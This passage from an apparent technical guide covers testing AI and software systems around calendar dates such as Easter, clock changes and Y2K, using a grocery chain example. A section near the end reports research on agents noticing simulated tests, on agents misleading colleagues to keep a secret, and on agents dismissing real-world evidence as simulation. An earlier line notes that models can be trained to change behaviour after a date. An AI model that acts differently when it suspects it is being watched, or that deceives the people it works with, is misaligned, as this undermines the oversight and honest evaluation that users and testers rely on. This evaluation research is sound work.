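Using the same years for both months is important because some models respond more to the year than to the month. According to Zahran and colleagues, the year had the largest effect on the output of Mistral and gpt-oss, while the month had the largest effect on the Llama models. A tester who compared May 2025 with December 2026 could mistake one effect for the other.

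For the final step, the standard error gives the typical size of a chance difference between the two monthly averages. If the averages for individual dates within a month have a standard deviation of *s*, and there are *k* dates in each month, then

standard error = *s* × √(2/*k*).

Suppose December's average is again 212 characters lower. If *s* is 100 characters, the standard error with 12 dates is 41, and the gap is more than five times as large, which would be strong evidence of a difference between the months. If *s* is 300 characters, the standard error is 122, and the gap could easily be chance. Lynch's test had only one date in each month, so it could not distinguish these cases.

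The tester can avoid assuming a bell curve by shuffling the labels. A program randomly assigns "May" and "December" to the 24 averages, keeping the number of each label the same within each year, and recalculates the gap. It repeats this thousands of times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles produce a gap as large as the real one, in either direction, the month probably matters.

A test of all 12 months needs a stricter limit. If no month had any effect and the tests were independent, there would still be about a 46% chance (1 − 0.95¹²) that at least one month would appear to have an effect at the 5% limit. Dividing the limit by 12, to about 0.4%, corrects for this. The tester should also score answer quality, since a grocery customer is more likely to suffer from a wrong answer than from a short one.

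This design works only if the tester controls the date. When the provider's servers insert the date, as with GPT-5.1, the tester has to wait for each day to arrive, and the provider may update the model in the meantime.

### When to fix the date and when to vary it

The right choice depends on the purpose of the test:

| Purpose | Date to use |
|---|---|
| Compare two models or versions | The same date, or the same set of dates, for both |
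| Reproduce an earlier result | The date of the earlier run |
| Estimate how well a product will work in use | Many ordinary dates |
| Test a holiday or deadline | The event's date and ordinary dates near it |

Suppose the grocery chain tests its agent on 500 questions in June, updates it, and tests it again in July. The new version gets ten fewer questions right. If the change of date flips 6.6% of answers between right and wrong, with either direction equally likely, it alone could move the score by up to about 11 questions in 95% of such comparisons. The chain can't attribute the drop to the update until it has tested both versions with the same date.

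Teams usually have to set a fixed date themselves. Zahran and colleagues examined 11 widely used evaluation tools and leaderboards, and none set one by default. They also read 16 papers that had tested models whose templates insert the current date. None reported the date, although 13 named the type of graphics processor. Recording the date with each result takes almost no effort.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend removing the date from the template where possible, or otherwise fixing and reporting it. Removing it makes sense for a maths benchmark but not for the chain's agent, which can't tell customers whether the shop is open tomorrow without knowing what day it is. The chain should test the agent with the same kind of system prompt it uses in practice.

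Using a fixed date makes a comparison fair, but the scores may not be typical, because one model may happen to do well on that date and the other badly. If the choice between two models is close, the chain could test both on ten dates and compare their averages. Since no date is consistently better, it can choose the ordinary dates at random.

Varying the date may also reveal deliberate changes in behaviour, because developers can train a model to act differently after a particular date.

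Where a mistake could injure someone, as with advice about nuts, the chain should require the right answer on every test date, not just a good average. It may also be safer to have a fixed rule supply the allergen list from the product database, so that the answer doesn't depend on the model's wording that day.

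## Running whole systems at a simulated date

Backtests and prompt tests each examine one part of a product. On Easter Sunday, the grocery chain's agent will also depend on an opening-hours database, a booking tool, a payment company and the clocks of all the computers involved. Some faults appear only when these work together. Testers can look for such faults in advance by setting a copy of the whole system to a simulated date, so that it behaves as if that day had come.

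This mainly tests fixed rules and the connections between components. It can show whether the ordering model receives the right inputs on the day, and what the rest of the system does with its predictions. The model still needs a backtest, because running the system at a simulated date can't show how many people will buy lamb at Easter.

### Replacing the clock

There are several ways to change the date, and most tests of a complete system need more than one.

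| Method | What it changes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Set a computer's clock | Every program on that computer | Other computers and outside services |
| Intercept a program's requests for the time | That program only | Programs that read the time by another route |
| Pass the time to the code as an input | Code written to accept it | Older code and bought-in software |
| Change the system-prompt date | What the language model reads | The model's tools, which read their own clocks |

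Most computers regularly correct their clocks over the network, so unless the tester turns this off, the simulated date may revert to today's date within minutes. Before the test starts, the tester should check and record the current date and time on every component, including the database and the scheduler, because one component on the wrong date can invalidate the whole run.

### Running through Easter weekend

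Since Britain's clocks go forward on Easter Sunday in 2027, the chain could test both changes in one run:

1. Copy the system to computers that can't reach real customers, suppliers or bank accounts, and save its complete starting state.
2. Load data that suits the date, and set every clock to 6 p.m. on Saturday 27 March 2027.
3. Start the system and give it normal work, including open conversations, half-finished bookings and jobs waiting in queues.
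4. Let the clocks run at normal speed through midnight and the missing hour between 1 and 2 a.m., without restarting anything.
5. Continue until Tuesday 30 March, the first ordinary working day in England.
6. Compare the outputs with answers written down before the test.
7. Restore the saved state. Setting the clocks back instead would leave orders and log entries dated in the future.

The checks might include these:

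| Simulated time | Check | Right result | Likely source of a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturday, 11:50 p.m. | Customer asks whether the large Leeds shop is open tomorrow | No | Model, or opening-hours table |
| Sunday, 12:10 a.m. | Same question in the same conversation | Yes, with bank holiday hours | Code that sets the date once per conversation |
| Sunday, 3 a.m. | Stock count scheduled for 1:30 a.m. | It ran exactly once | Scheduler |
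| Sunday, 9 a.m. | Delivery times in the customer's app and the driver's schedule | They match | Old clock rules in one of them |
| Tuesday, noon | Weekend refunds | Each customer received one refund | Code that retries failed payments |

The test should then start again from the saved state, this time with the system off until Sunday morning, because starting after a boundary can produce different faults from crossing it. For example, the clock on some 32-bit Windows 10 computers can jump to April 2160 if the computer is off in January 2038, when the older count of seconds runs out, and someone turns it on later. A tester who kept the computer running throughout would miss this fault.

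Recovery needs its own measurement, because a system can answer correctly on Tuesday while still working through Sunday's messages. If *B* messages are waiting, staff can handle *c* an hour and *a* new ones arrive each hour, the backlog will last

*B* / (*c* − *a*) hours.

If 600 messages are waiting, 50 more arrive each hour and staff can handle 80 an hour, clearing the backlog takes 20 working hours. If staff can handle only 55 an hour, it takes 120.

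### Faults that come from the test itself

Some failures at a simulated date would never happen on the real one. Websites and internal services prove their identity with digital certificates, which expire. Under rules that took effect in March 2026, a new certificate for a public website can last at most 200 days, so one from 1 December 2026 will expire by mid-June 2027. It will work at a simulated Easter 2027 but fail at a simulated Christmas 2027. The chain will presumably have renewed it before the real Christmas. Testers can create their own certificates for the simulated period. Turning off certificate checks would be quicker but would remove a step that can itself fail, as it did at Azure in 2012.

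Outside services usually stay on real time. Amazon's cloud storage, for instance, rejects a request if its timestamp is more than 15 minutes from Amazon's clock. A payment company's test site may treat a March order as an error in December. If the agent can search the web, it will find December's news even though its system prompt gives a date in March.

The usual solution is a stand-in, a small program that returns what the real service would return on the simulated date. However, the person who writes the stand-in has to guess how the real service will behave. A stand-in for Google Calendar that used the same outdated clock rules as Calendly would have hidden the fault in Calendly's British Columbia bookings. Only a joint test with the company that runs the real service can check the guess.

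**Side effects of the jump.** Moving a clock from 5 December 2026 to 27 March 2027 skips 112 days. If the chain deletes chat records after 90 days, the system may delete every record in the test copy. The scheduler may also run 112 missed daily jobs at once. To avoid both problems, testers should set the clocks and load suitable data before starting any programs.

**Dates in a cache.** A cache stores recent answers so that a program doesn't have to look them up again. Suppose the agent's server looks up "today's opening hours" at 8 p.m. on the Saturday before Easter and keeps the answer for 24 hours. The agent may then tell customers for most of Easter Sunday that the Leeds shop is open. A test that began on Sunday with an empty cache would miss this error, which is the main reason to let a running system cross midnight.

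**Data from the wrong period.** At the simulated Easter, the chain's latest real sales would be 16 weeks old. The ordering model might treat the gap as a collapse in demand and order almost nothing. The tester could fill the gap by moving last year's records forward. Easter 2026 fell on 5 April, exactly 51 weeks before Easter 2027, so adding 357 days lines up both Easter and the days of the week. But it moves the end-of-March payday to 23 March and the 23-hour day of the clock change to 21 March, a week too early. No single shift lines up every date, so the tester has to correct the misplaced dates by hand or leave them out of the results.

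Artificial sales records avoid these conflicts, but whoever creates them decides how the customers behave. A good forecast on such data shows that the model and its inputs work together, but it doesn't show that the model will forecast real Easter sales well.

### Rehearsing the year 2000

Preparing computers for the year 2000 probably involved the largest use of simulated dates so far. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so they could treat 2000 as 1900. The fault was in fixed rules, but finding it in one program was not enough, because banks, governments and suppliers constantly exchanged data containing dates.

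In November 1998, the US General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal agencies for Congress, issued a guide to year 2000 testing. GAO told agencies to set up the staff, tools and computers for testing, then test in four stages: individual programs, groups of programs, complete systems, and finally all the linked systems behind a service, including those of other organisations. GAO noted that testing was taking 50% to 70% of the time and resources of year 2000 projects.

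Test plans of the period covered several critical dates, not just the start of the new century. Common choices included these:

| Date | Reason to test it |
|---|---|
| 9 September 1999 | Some programs used 9999 to mark missing dates or the end of a file |
| 1 October 1999 | The US government's fiscal year 2000 began |
| 1 January 2000 | Two-digit years went from 99 to 00 |
| 3 January 2000 | First working day of the year |
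| 29 February 2000 | Some programs wrongly treated 2000 as an ordinary year |
| 31 December 2000 | Day 366 |

The US securities industry rehearsed the change to 2000 together because no firm could test it alone. At the time, the buyer's money and the seller's shares changed hands three working days after a US share trade. A trade on Wednesday 29 December 1999 would therefore settle on Monday 3 January 2000, so brokers, exchanges and clearing houses all had to handle a date in 2000 while it was still 1999.

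The Securities Industry Association, a trade body, organised a trial with about 30 firms in July 1998. About 400 firms took part in the main tests, on weekends in March and April 1999. The firms set their test systems to the last three trading days of 1999 and the first of 2000, and passed simulated trades to each other from sale to settlement. They found very few date errors, although many firms had already repaired and tested their own systems.

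Few serious failures followed in January 2000. That doesn't prove the tests were worth their cost, because some countries that spent much less, such as Italy, also had few failures. But those countries often used the same commercial software, which its makers had repaired and tested elsewhere. The checks also missed some faults, including the one that gave pregnant women in Sheffield wrong risk results.

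### Japan's new era

Japan numbers its years from the start of each emperor's reign. The year 2019 began as Heisei 31 but became year 1 of a new era on 1 May, when a new emperor took the throne. The previous change had been in 1989, so much of the software in use had never gone through one. The government set the date more than a year ahead but announced the new era's name, Reiwa, only on 1 April 2019.

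Developers could start testing before they knew the new era's name. A 2018 version of Windows 10 included a placeholder for the era, so they could check whether their programs switched eras on the right day and restarted the count at year 1. In September 2018, the organisation behind Unicode, the standard that gives each written character a number, reserved a number for the new era's symbol. Developers had to wait until April to test the name, for example to check whether it printed correctly.

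Some systems still failed. On 30 April, cash machines in Japan showed customers 1989 as the year their transfers would go through. A fixed rule had probably changed the year to 1 but kept the old era, Heisei, whose first year was 1989. Testers could have exposed this with the placeholder by requesting a transfer on the last day of the old era for payment in the new one.

A company can use placeholders for other changes whose dates are known before their details. If the grocery chain knew that an allergen rule would start on 1 October but didn't have the final wording, it could load a dummy rule in August and check that the agent began to use it on the simulated 1 October. It would then only need to test the wording in September.

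### Agents in a simulated year of trading

Researchers also use simulated time to test AI agents on work that would take months. *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) had 18 language models run online shops through a simulated 2026. Each model started with ¥100,000 and made five attempts. It could open up to four shops at once, and had to bargain with suppliers, set prices and ship orders. Most actions took 10 to 60 minutes of a ten-hour working day.

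Fixed rules determine how much customers buy. For each product, the program starts from a basic level of demand and multiplies it by factors for the price, the shop's reputation and the calendar. The calendar factors are large:

| Factor | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| Weekend | 1.3 |
| Month | 0.6 to 1.7, depending on the type of shop |
| Promotion with a 30% discount | 1.8 to 3.5, depending on the promotion |
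| Event such as a storm or heatwave | 0.2 to 3, depending on the event and the type of shop |

If *M* is a promotion's maximum multiplier and *d* is the discount, the multiplier for a shop that joins is

1 + (*M* − 1) × min(1, *d* / 30%).

In the largest promotion, *M* is 3.5, so a 15% discount multiplies demand by 2.25 and a 30% discount multiplies it by 3.5, with no further increase for deeper discounts. The program then limits demand to what the shop and product category can absorb. For one accessory on a promotion Saturday, these limits cut expected demand from 128 units to 9, so the multipliers alone don't predict actual sales well.

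The calendar has eight promotions and ten market events. Agents usually get news of a promotion about a week ahead, without its dates or size, but get news of an event only as it begins. They can therefore stock up for a particular promotion but not for a particular storm. The promotions have invented names, because a model that recognised China's largest shopping festival could set prices from memory. This makes the test a fairer measure of adaptation, but it means the test doesn't measure whether a model can use what it knows about real holidays.

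Even a careful simulation can contain an event that doesn't work as described. Fan and colleagues found that their November materials shortage includes a rise in suppliers' costs that the program never applies, so deliveries slow down but prices stay the same. Before testing any agents, evaluators should run each event and check that it has all its intended effects.

### What a whole-year score leaves unknown

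GPT-5.6 Sol finished with the most money, an average of ¥1.43 million, and Qwen3.5-Plus with the least, about ¥1,100. Ten of the 90 attempts ended in bankruptcy. The main score is total assets at the end of the year, and six other rankings cover bargaining, fraud avoidance, cash management, efficiency, operations and learning. None of the seven rankings measures how well a model handled a promotion or an event.

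This is a large gap, because promotions and events cover 119 days of the simulated year, about a third. Two models could each finish with ¥400,000, one by preparing well for every promotion and the other by missing them all but bargaining harder with suppliers. Models that joined more promotions did finish with more money, and Fan and colleagues conclude from this that neglecting events doesn't explain failure. But having more money also lets a model buy more stock and join more promotions, so the link doesn't show how much the promotions helped.

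Calendar effects are also hard to distinguish from the effects of starting or ending an attempt when both occur around New Year. Across the 90 attempts, agents lost 46 orders in the first two weeks of the year and 115 in the last two because they didn't ship them in time. New Year may have caused these losses, but every attempt began on 1 January and all those that avoided bankruptcy ended on 31 December, so the agents may instead have been slow to set up a routine and quick to abandon it. Starting some attempts in July would separate the two explanations.

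Pan, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Business Arena*, tested 15 models on a similar job, running a shop that sells to businesses in other countries. The agent has to look up festival dates in a calendar. It also gets advance signs of other market events, but some are false rumours, so it has to decide which to believe.

Each model made ten attempts, starting with $80,000. Average final wealth ranged from $20,856 for MiniMax M2.5 to $188,488 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, while the best expert-designed strategy reached $436,195. The leaderboard uses only final wealth, and each model's published profile covers skills such as pricing, advertising and compliance over the whole attempt. A reader can't tell from these results whether a model never opened the festival calendar or read it and ordered too late.

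In a separate experiment, Pan and colleagues showed that market events matter in this simulation by comparing strategies that differed only in how they responded to signs of an event. Compared with following every rumour, checking the evidence first earned $6,600 more and ignoring events earned $17,300 less. Because the strategies were fixed and the models made no decisions of their own, the experiment shows how much good judgement about events is worth but not which models have it.

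### A paired test of one event

Evaluators could measure the response to one event by running the same system with the event present, absent and moved to another date. This is a proposal, not an established test, but the two simulations already contain most of what it needs. For each measure,

effect of the event = result with the event − result without it.

All three versions should start from the same saved state, several weeks before the event, because separate attempts vary so much. In *E-Commerce Bench*, Claude Fable 5's final assets had a standard deviation of ¥188,000. With five separate attempts for each version, the standard error of the difference would be 188,000 × √(2/5), or about ¥119,000, so an event that changed final assets by ¥100,000 would be very hard to detect. *Business Arena* can already save and restore the agent's context, its files and the market together.

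The versions should also use the same random numbers for customers. *E-Commerce Bench* derives these from the product and the date, so removing a promotion doesn't change them. The language model may still act differently each time, so each version needs several runs. The tester should also compare repeated runs without the event, including some with harmless wording changes, because small edits, such as a new date in the system prompt, can change some answers by chance.

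The tester then scores three periods separately. For the grocery chain's ordering system at Easter, the measures could be:

- **Preparation:** the share of extra stock that arrives by Thursday.
- **The event:** sales lost to empty shelves from Good Friday to Easter Monday.
- **Recovery:** food thrown away in the following week, and the days until orders return to normal.

A system that doubles every order would do well in the first two periods, but its waste would show up in the third. The run without Easter is needed because shops throw away some food every week, and only the difference in waste between the two runs is due to the holiday.

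Moving the event can separate two causes that share a date. Suppose the chain's agent answers 200 questions on each of two Sundays in 2027. The real clock change stays on 28 March, while the tester moves Easter to 4 April or removes it. The figures in this table are invented:

| Version | Wrong answers on 28 March | Wrong answers on 4 April |
|---|---|---|
| Easter on 28 March | 30 | 2 |
| No Easter | 12 | 2 |
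| Easter moved to 4 April | 12 | 20 |

An ordinary Sunday produces 2 wrong answers. The clock change adds 10, since there are 12 on 28 March without Easter. Easter adds 18, whichever Sunday it falls on. These three numbers add up to the 30 errors in the first row. If the first row had shown 45, the tester would have to look for a fault that occurs only when the two changes coincide.

The moved version also shows whether an agent uses the calendar it receives or a pattern from its training data. An agent that stocks up in late March in all three versions is probably not using the calendar. But a language model's training data may include the real date of Easter 2027, 28 March, and the model may then treat the moved date as an error. Testers can avoid this by using an invented promotion instead, or an extra bank holiday that a government could plausibly announce.

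### When agents notice the clock

Testing with a simulated date works only if the system responds as it would on the real date. Ordinary code doesn't assess whether a date is real, but an AI agent may work out that its surroundings are artificial.

In *Trilemma*, Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026) found evidence of this in a simulated office. Five agents in each run had to agree on who would do which task before a deadline, while some of them kept a colleague's secret. The study was mainly about honesty, but a language model also searched the agents' written reasoning for signs that they suspected a simulation or a test. The search covered seven open models and 350 agents.

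Of those, 90 (26%) treated the situation, the people or the data as invented. Another 38 (11%) noticed only that the environment was simulated, and most of their remarks were about a clock that moved forward each time they used a tool. One agent worked out that each check for new messages took about five seconds of simulated time, so four minutes would take about 48 checks.

Two DeepSeek models accounted for 71 of the 90 agents that suspected an invented situation, while GLM models accounted for 30 of the 38 that noticed only the simulation. The true counts may be higher, since an agent can respond to a suspicion without writing it down.

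An agent that thinks it is being tested can skew the results of a calendar test in either direction. It may check the holiday hours more carefully than it would for a real customer, and so pass the test but fail on the actual holiday. Or it may take less care because no real customer will suffer. Some agents in the simulated office dismissed odd messages or timestamps as quirks of the scenario, but at a clock change, an odd timestamp may be the fault the agent should report.

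It is unclear how much this changes behaviour. Among the agents with a secret to protect, 83% of those that suspected an invented situation misled their colleagues, as did 74% of those that showed no suspicion. Taraz and colleagues conclude that a large effect is unlikely. But only 41 of these agents were suspicious, so the 95% range for the difference is about −6 to +23 percentage points, even if every agent is treated as independent. Misleading a colleague is also very different from forgetting a bank holiday, so the result is only indirect evidence about calendar tests.

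In *E-Commerce Bench*, the agents are instructed that "the simulation ends" if they go bankrupt, and the clock moves with their actions. The results therefore describe agents that had good reason to believe no real money was at stake.

Testers can make a false date less obvious by letting the clock run at a steady speed, whatever the agent does. A three-day test then takes three days, although the tester can skip periods when no agent is working. File dates, emails and search results should match the simulated date. The tester should also search the agents' reasoning for remarks about the clock and report how many agents noticed that the date was false. To measure how noticing affects scores, it would be better to give the same model the same tasks twice, once with a steady clock and once with a clock that jumps at every action. Comparing the scores of agents that noticed with the rest is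 not enough, because the two groups may contain different models.

The opposite mistake, treating the real world as a simulation, is more dangerous. Taraz and colleagues cite a report by the UK government's AI Security Institute on agents that kept reasoning they might be in a simulation and explained away evidence that they were on the real internet. This is a strong reason to cut a test system off completely from real customers and payments instead of relying on the agent to distinguish real orders from simulated ones.

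On the real Easter Sunday, the chain can check how realistic its rehearsal was by asking the live agent the same questions and comparing the answers. If the live agent makes mistakes that did not appear in the rehearsal, the testers can look for the difference between the two systems before they rehearse Christmas.

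## Release, monitoring and fallback around a known date

After testing, the grocery chain has to decide for each event whether to release the system as it is, restrict what it does, run it with extra staff, or switch to a fallback (a simpler rule, an older model or a person). The choice depends on a limit, such as the highest acceptable error rate. The chain should set this limit before anyone sees the test results, because people who have seen a score can easily find reasons to accept it.

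### A separate limit for each event

One limit on the annual average would hide the bad days, so each event needs its own. The chain's limits for 2027 might look like this:

| Event | Limit | If the system misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Easter Sunday | Agent gives wrong opening hours in under 1.5% of answers | A fixed rule answers questions about opening hours |
| New allergen rule | Agent makes no mistakes on any test date | A fixed rule shows the allergen list from the product database |
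| Clocks go back | Every component converts the test times correctly | The chain takes no bookings for that Sunday morning |
| Christmas week | Ordering model beats last year's sales in backtests and is never more than 20% too low | Managers order fresh food by hand |

The Easter limit comes from comparing costs. Suppose 20,000 customers ask the agent about opening hours that day, and a wrong answer costs £5 on average in wasted journeys and lost sales. If *e* is the share of wrong answers, leaving the agent on will cost

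20,000 × *e* × £5 = £100,000 × *e*.

In a test of 100 questions, the agent got eight wrong. The chain then estimates the cost of each option:

| Option | Wrong answers | Cost of wrong answers | Other costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the agent on | 1,600 | £8,000 | £0 | £8,000 |
| Leave it on, with staff who catch half of its mistakes | 800 | £4,000 | £2,500 | £6,500 |
| Use a fixed rule for opening hours | 200 | £1,000 | £500 | £1,500 |
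| Switch the agent off and have staff answer | 200 | £1,000 | £9,000 | £10,000 |

If the only alternative were switching the agent off, the chain should leave it on while its error rate was below 10%. The fixed rule costs much less than switching off, so the limit falls to 1.5%. The right limit therefore depends on the best available alternative as well as on the harm.

Eight mistakes in 100 questions are consistent with a true error rate of roughly 4% to 15%. At 15%, leaving the agent on would cost more than switching it off. At 4%, leaving it on would cost £4,000, which is still more than the fixed rule, so the chain can choose the fixed rule without more testing. If the chain later improves the agent and wants to use it at Easter, the agent will need to answer about 200 varied questions without a mistake for the chain to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1.5%.

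All these figures assume that the opening-hours table is correct. If it wrongly lists the Leeds shop as open, the agent, the fixed rule and the staff who read the table will all mislead customers. A fallback can't protect against a fault it shares with the main system. Even a 5% chance of such an error adds nearly £5,000 to the expected cost of each option, so having a second person check the table may be the best use of an hour.

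The decision needs a deadline too. If the Christmas food order goes out on 12 December and managers need a week to prepare it by hand, the chain has to finish testing and decide by 5 December.

### Rehearsing the traffic

A sales peak can overload a website even if every prediction is right, so large retailers rehearse it. *How Zalando prepares for Cyber Week* (Ocytko, 2020) describes how one online fashion retailer does this. Zalando's busiest minute in 2019 brought 7,200 orders, up from 4,200 the year before. The company runs programs that browse its live website like customers and order test products. These orders go through stock control and payment, but the system drops them before anyone packs them. If real customers have trouble during a test, staff have to notice quickly and stop it.

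Shopify, which hosts online shops for other businesses, ran five large tests between April and October 2025, the last of which reached 200 million requests a minute (Shopify, 2025). Partway through, it added simulated customers who had logged in, and these ran into limits that anonymous browsing never reached. The fourth test overloaded the system enough to trigger an unplanned switch between regions, and engineers then found delays in bringing regions back online. A company that rehearses its fallback should also rehearse returning to the main system.

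Like artificial sales records, these tests show very little about a model's accuracy, because a script decides what the customers buy. AWS (2025), Amazon's cloud business, reports that it ran more than 6,800 experiments with deliberate faults for the 2025 Prime Day sale, and that its machine-learning service handled over 626 billion requests to models during the event. Neither number measures how many of the predictions were right.

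Part of Shopify's analytics system was new in 2025 and had never been through a holiday peak. Engineers could make up for this with artificial traffic, because a server responds to a request the same way whoever sends it. Artificial traffic would not make up for the lack of a Christmas in an ordering model's training data.

Heavy traffic can still make a system's decisions worse. Suppose a shop has a fixed rule that approves an order whenever its fraud model takes more than half a second to respond. If the model is slow on Black Friday, more fraud will get through because the rule will decide more orders, even though the model is as accurate as ever. A load test can expose this problem if testers count how many decisions came from the model and how many from the rule.

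Emergency measures can have a similar effect. Zalando got through its 2015 peak partly by pausing background work that it didn't need for taking orders. If a paused job normally updates a model's inputs, the model will work from old data. Testers also have to keep test orders out of the training data, or those orders may inflate the next demand forecast.

### Freezing changes

Many companies stop releasing software changes before a peak, a practice called a code freeze. According to *Code Freezes* (Orosz, 2023), most large technology companies do this around Thanksgiving and again from Christmas to New Year. At Amazon, a team needs a director's approval to release a change on a "restricted" day and a vice-president's on a "blocked" day. Microsoft's Bing team lets existing experiments continue but doesn't start new ones.

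Companies usually freeze code over the holidays because fewer staff are available to deal with a fault, as Loops' *Our first Code Freeze* explains. But a freeze can encourage engineers to rush changes in before it starts. The technology company Button tries to avoid this by making approval gradually stricter as Black Friday approaches.

It is hard to tell how much a freeze helps. OneSignal, which sends notifications for other companies, extended a freeze around the 2020 US election and had no downtime, but it might have had none anyway. It released one important fix during the freeze. Its engineers found the long freeze painful and doubted that it had been necessary.

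A code freeze doesn't necessarily stop trained models from changing. The ordering model may retrain every night, and the company that supplies the agent's language model may update it. The chain has to decide separately whether to allow each of these changes. Nightly retraining helps a model respond to an unexpected rise in sales, but it may also cause the model to keep predicting Christmas-level sales after the peak has passed.

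A freeze can also keep a calendar error in place. Parts of northwestern Ontario dropped their 2026 clock change with only 19 days' notice, so a month-long freeze with no exceptions would have blocked the new clock rules. The chain should exempt holiday tables, time zone updates and legal changes, and practise releasing one of them during a freeze. It should also run its final tests after the freeze begins, because any change engineers add after the tests would leave customers using a version that hasn't been tested.

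### Why alarms fail on holidays

A monitoring system compares a live measure, such as orders per day, with a baseline, the value expected on a normal day. If the gap is too large, an alarm goes off. On a holiday, the baseline may be wrong, which can cause a false alarm or hide a real fault.

The next table shows both problems, using invented figures for the chain's online orders around Easter 2027. The alarm goes off when orders are more than 30% below the baseline.

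| | Thursday 25 March: a fault blocks half of all orders | Easter Sunday, 28 March: no fault |
|---|---|---|
| Actual orders | 10,000 | 4,000 |
| Same weekday last week | 10,000 (no difference, no alarm) | 10,000 (60% lower, false alarm) |
| Same week last year | 9,500 (5% higher, no alarm) | 9,500 (58% lower, false alarm) |
| Expected Easter pattern | 19,000 (47% lower, alarm) | 4,200 (5% lower, no alarm) |

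On the Thursday, the fault halves orders on a very busy day, leaving a total that looks ordinary, so only the Easter pattern reveals it. On the Sunday, nothing is wrong, but customers order less than usual, so the other two baselines raise a false alarm.

Last week's figures are a good baseline for most of the year because they reflect recent growth. Figures from the same week last year suit gradual seasonal changes, such as rising ice-cream sales in June. They don't work for Easter 2027, because the matching week in 2026 was the week before Easter.

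To build the Easter pattern, the chain can take the matching day from last Easter and adjust it for growth:

expected orders = orders on the matching day × (ordinary orders now / ordinary orders last year).

If there were 18,050 orders on the Thursday before Easter 2026, and orders on an ordinary day have since risen from 9,500 to 10,000, the expected number for the next Thursday before Easter is 18,050 × 10,000 / 9,500 = 19,000.

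This baseline depends on very few past events. If the website was down for part of last Easter, the expected figure will be too low and could hide another fault. The alarm limit may also need to be wider than on ordinary days, which would let smaller faults go undetected. If the baseline uses the same holiday table as the ordering model, one wrong date will affect both. The model will then order too little food for Easter, and a monitor that compares its orders with the baseline will not raise an alarm.

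Some measures, such as the share of payments that fail, shouldn't change on a holiday. They don't need a seasonal baseline, but they vary more by chance on quiet days. Suppose 2% of payments normally fail, and an alarm goes off if at least 5% fail in an hour. With 1,000 payments an hour, this will almost never happen by chance. With 100 an hour, the chance is about 5% each hour, or roughly one false alarm a day. Counting over six hours instead would remove nearly all of these false alarms, but staff would learn of a real fault later.

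### When the outcome arrives too late

A monitor can only measure a model's accuracy once the right answers are known, which may be after the event. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, lists this among the main obstacles to checking deployed systems. Confirmed outcomes are often late or expensive to obtain, and sometimes never arrive.

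For example, suppose a fraud model wrongly approves 1% of orders in Black Friday week, but a week later cardholders have reported only a tenth of those orders. A chart that counts every unreported order as legitimate will show an error rate of 0.1%, which may make it look like the model's best week of the year. It is fairer to compare that rate with the one available a week after last year's Black Friday.

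When a shop uses a forecast to order stock, it may never learn the true demand. If it orders 100 Christmas cakes and sells all 100, the forecast looks perfect, even if 160 customers wanted one. Recording when each product sold out gives some idea of the missed sales.

The chain can get quicker evidence about its agent by having staff read a random sample of 200 conversations at noon on Easter Sunday. If 8% of conversations contain a mistake, staff should find about 16 in the sample, early enough to switch to the fallback that afternoon.

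### Telling the model about the event

When the people who run a system know something about an event that the model doesn't account for, they can adjust the model's predictions for a fixed period instead of switching it off. Google's advertising service has a well-documented version of this planned override.

Google's Smart Bidding uses machine learning to decide how much to bid for each advert. It relies partly on the conversion rate, the share of clicks that lead to a sale or another result the advertiser wants. Google's *About seasonality adjustments* explains that the system already allows for seasonal events, but advertisers can enter an adjustment when they expect a major change. They specify its start and end, the campaigns it covers and the expected change in the conversion rate, such as a 50% rise during a three-day sale. They can base this estimate on an earlier sale, as in the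 example in Google's *Introducing seasonality adjustments for Smart Bidding* (2019).

Google recommends adjustments for events of one to seven days and warns that they may work less well for events longer than 14 days. The adjustments end automatically, so the advertiser doesn't have to enter a matching reduction afterwards.

Google's *Create a seasonality adjustment* tells advertisers to make sure the information is correct, but not what happens if it is wrong. A simplified calculation gives an idea. If an advertiser wants to pay at most a target amount per sale, then

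highest bid per click = target cost per sale × expected conversion rate.

With a target of £20 and a usual conversion rate of 2%, the highest bid is £0.40. An adjustment of +50% raises the expected rate to 3% and the bid to £0.60. The result depends on what customers actually do:

| Actual conversion rate | Cost per sale at £0.60 a click | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | £30 | The advertiser overpays by half |
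| 3% | £20 | The estimate was right |
| 4% | £15 | Each sale is cheap, but a bid of £0.80 would have won more customers |

This assumes that the advertiser pays the full bid and that the system doesn't correct itself during the sale. In practice, the loss could be smaller.

Mistakes in entering the adjustment can do as much damage as a bad estimate. According to Google's *Create Seasonality Adjustments*, software that creates adjustments automatically has to send a multiplier between 0.1 and 10. A 50% rise is entered as 1.5. Entering 0.5 instead will halve the predicted conversion rate, and a range check won't catch the error. The start and end times follow the account's time zone. If a London shop's account is set to New York time, an adjustment entered as midnight for a sale that starts at midnight on Black Friday will begin five hours late.

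Another risk is counting the same effect twice. If the model already expects a rise on Black Friday, adding the full rise again makes its estimate too high. The same could happen if the grocery chain's managers added 30% to a Christmas forecast that already allowed for Christmas. PJM's staff made a related mistake with their holiday correction in December 2022.

The chain should therefore cap the size of any override, give it an end time and have a second person check it. It should also save the original forecast, because without it nobody can tell whether the managers' override was an improvement.

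### What rules and official guidance require

The European Union's AI Act places its strictest duties on high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who receives public benefits. The grocery chain's ordering model and agent would not normally be high-risk. Three articles of the Act are relevant to calendar tests, and they mainly bind the provider, usually the company that develops the system.

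Article 9 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the provider to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks and to test the system against measures and limits set in advance. *Article 15* (AI Act Service Desk) requires the system to be appropriately accurate and robust throughout its life, and the instructions for use must state its accuracy. *Article 72* (AI Act Service Desk) requires the provider to collect and analyse performance data after release, following a written monitoring plan.

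In July 2026 the EU postponed some of these duties, partly because technical standards were late, as European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains. The current dates are:

| Article | Applies from |
|---|---|
| 9 and 15, for uses that the Act lists as high-risk | 2 December 2027 |
| 9 and 15, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| 72 | 2 August 2026 |

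The dates for Articles 9 and 15 come from the amended *Article 113* and from artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*. Article 72 applies from the Act's general starting date, and Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* also lists it as applying since August 2026 for AI in regulated products.

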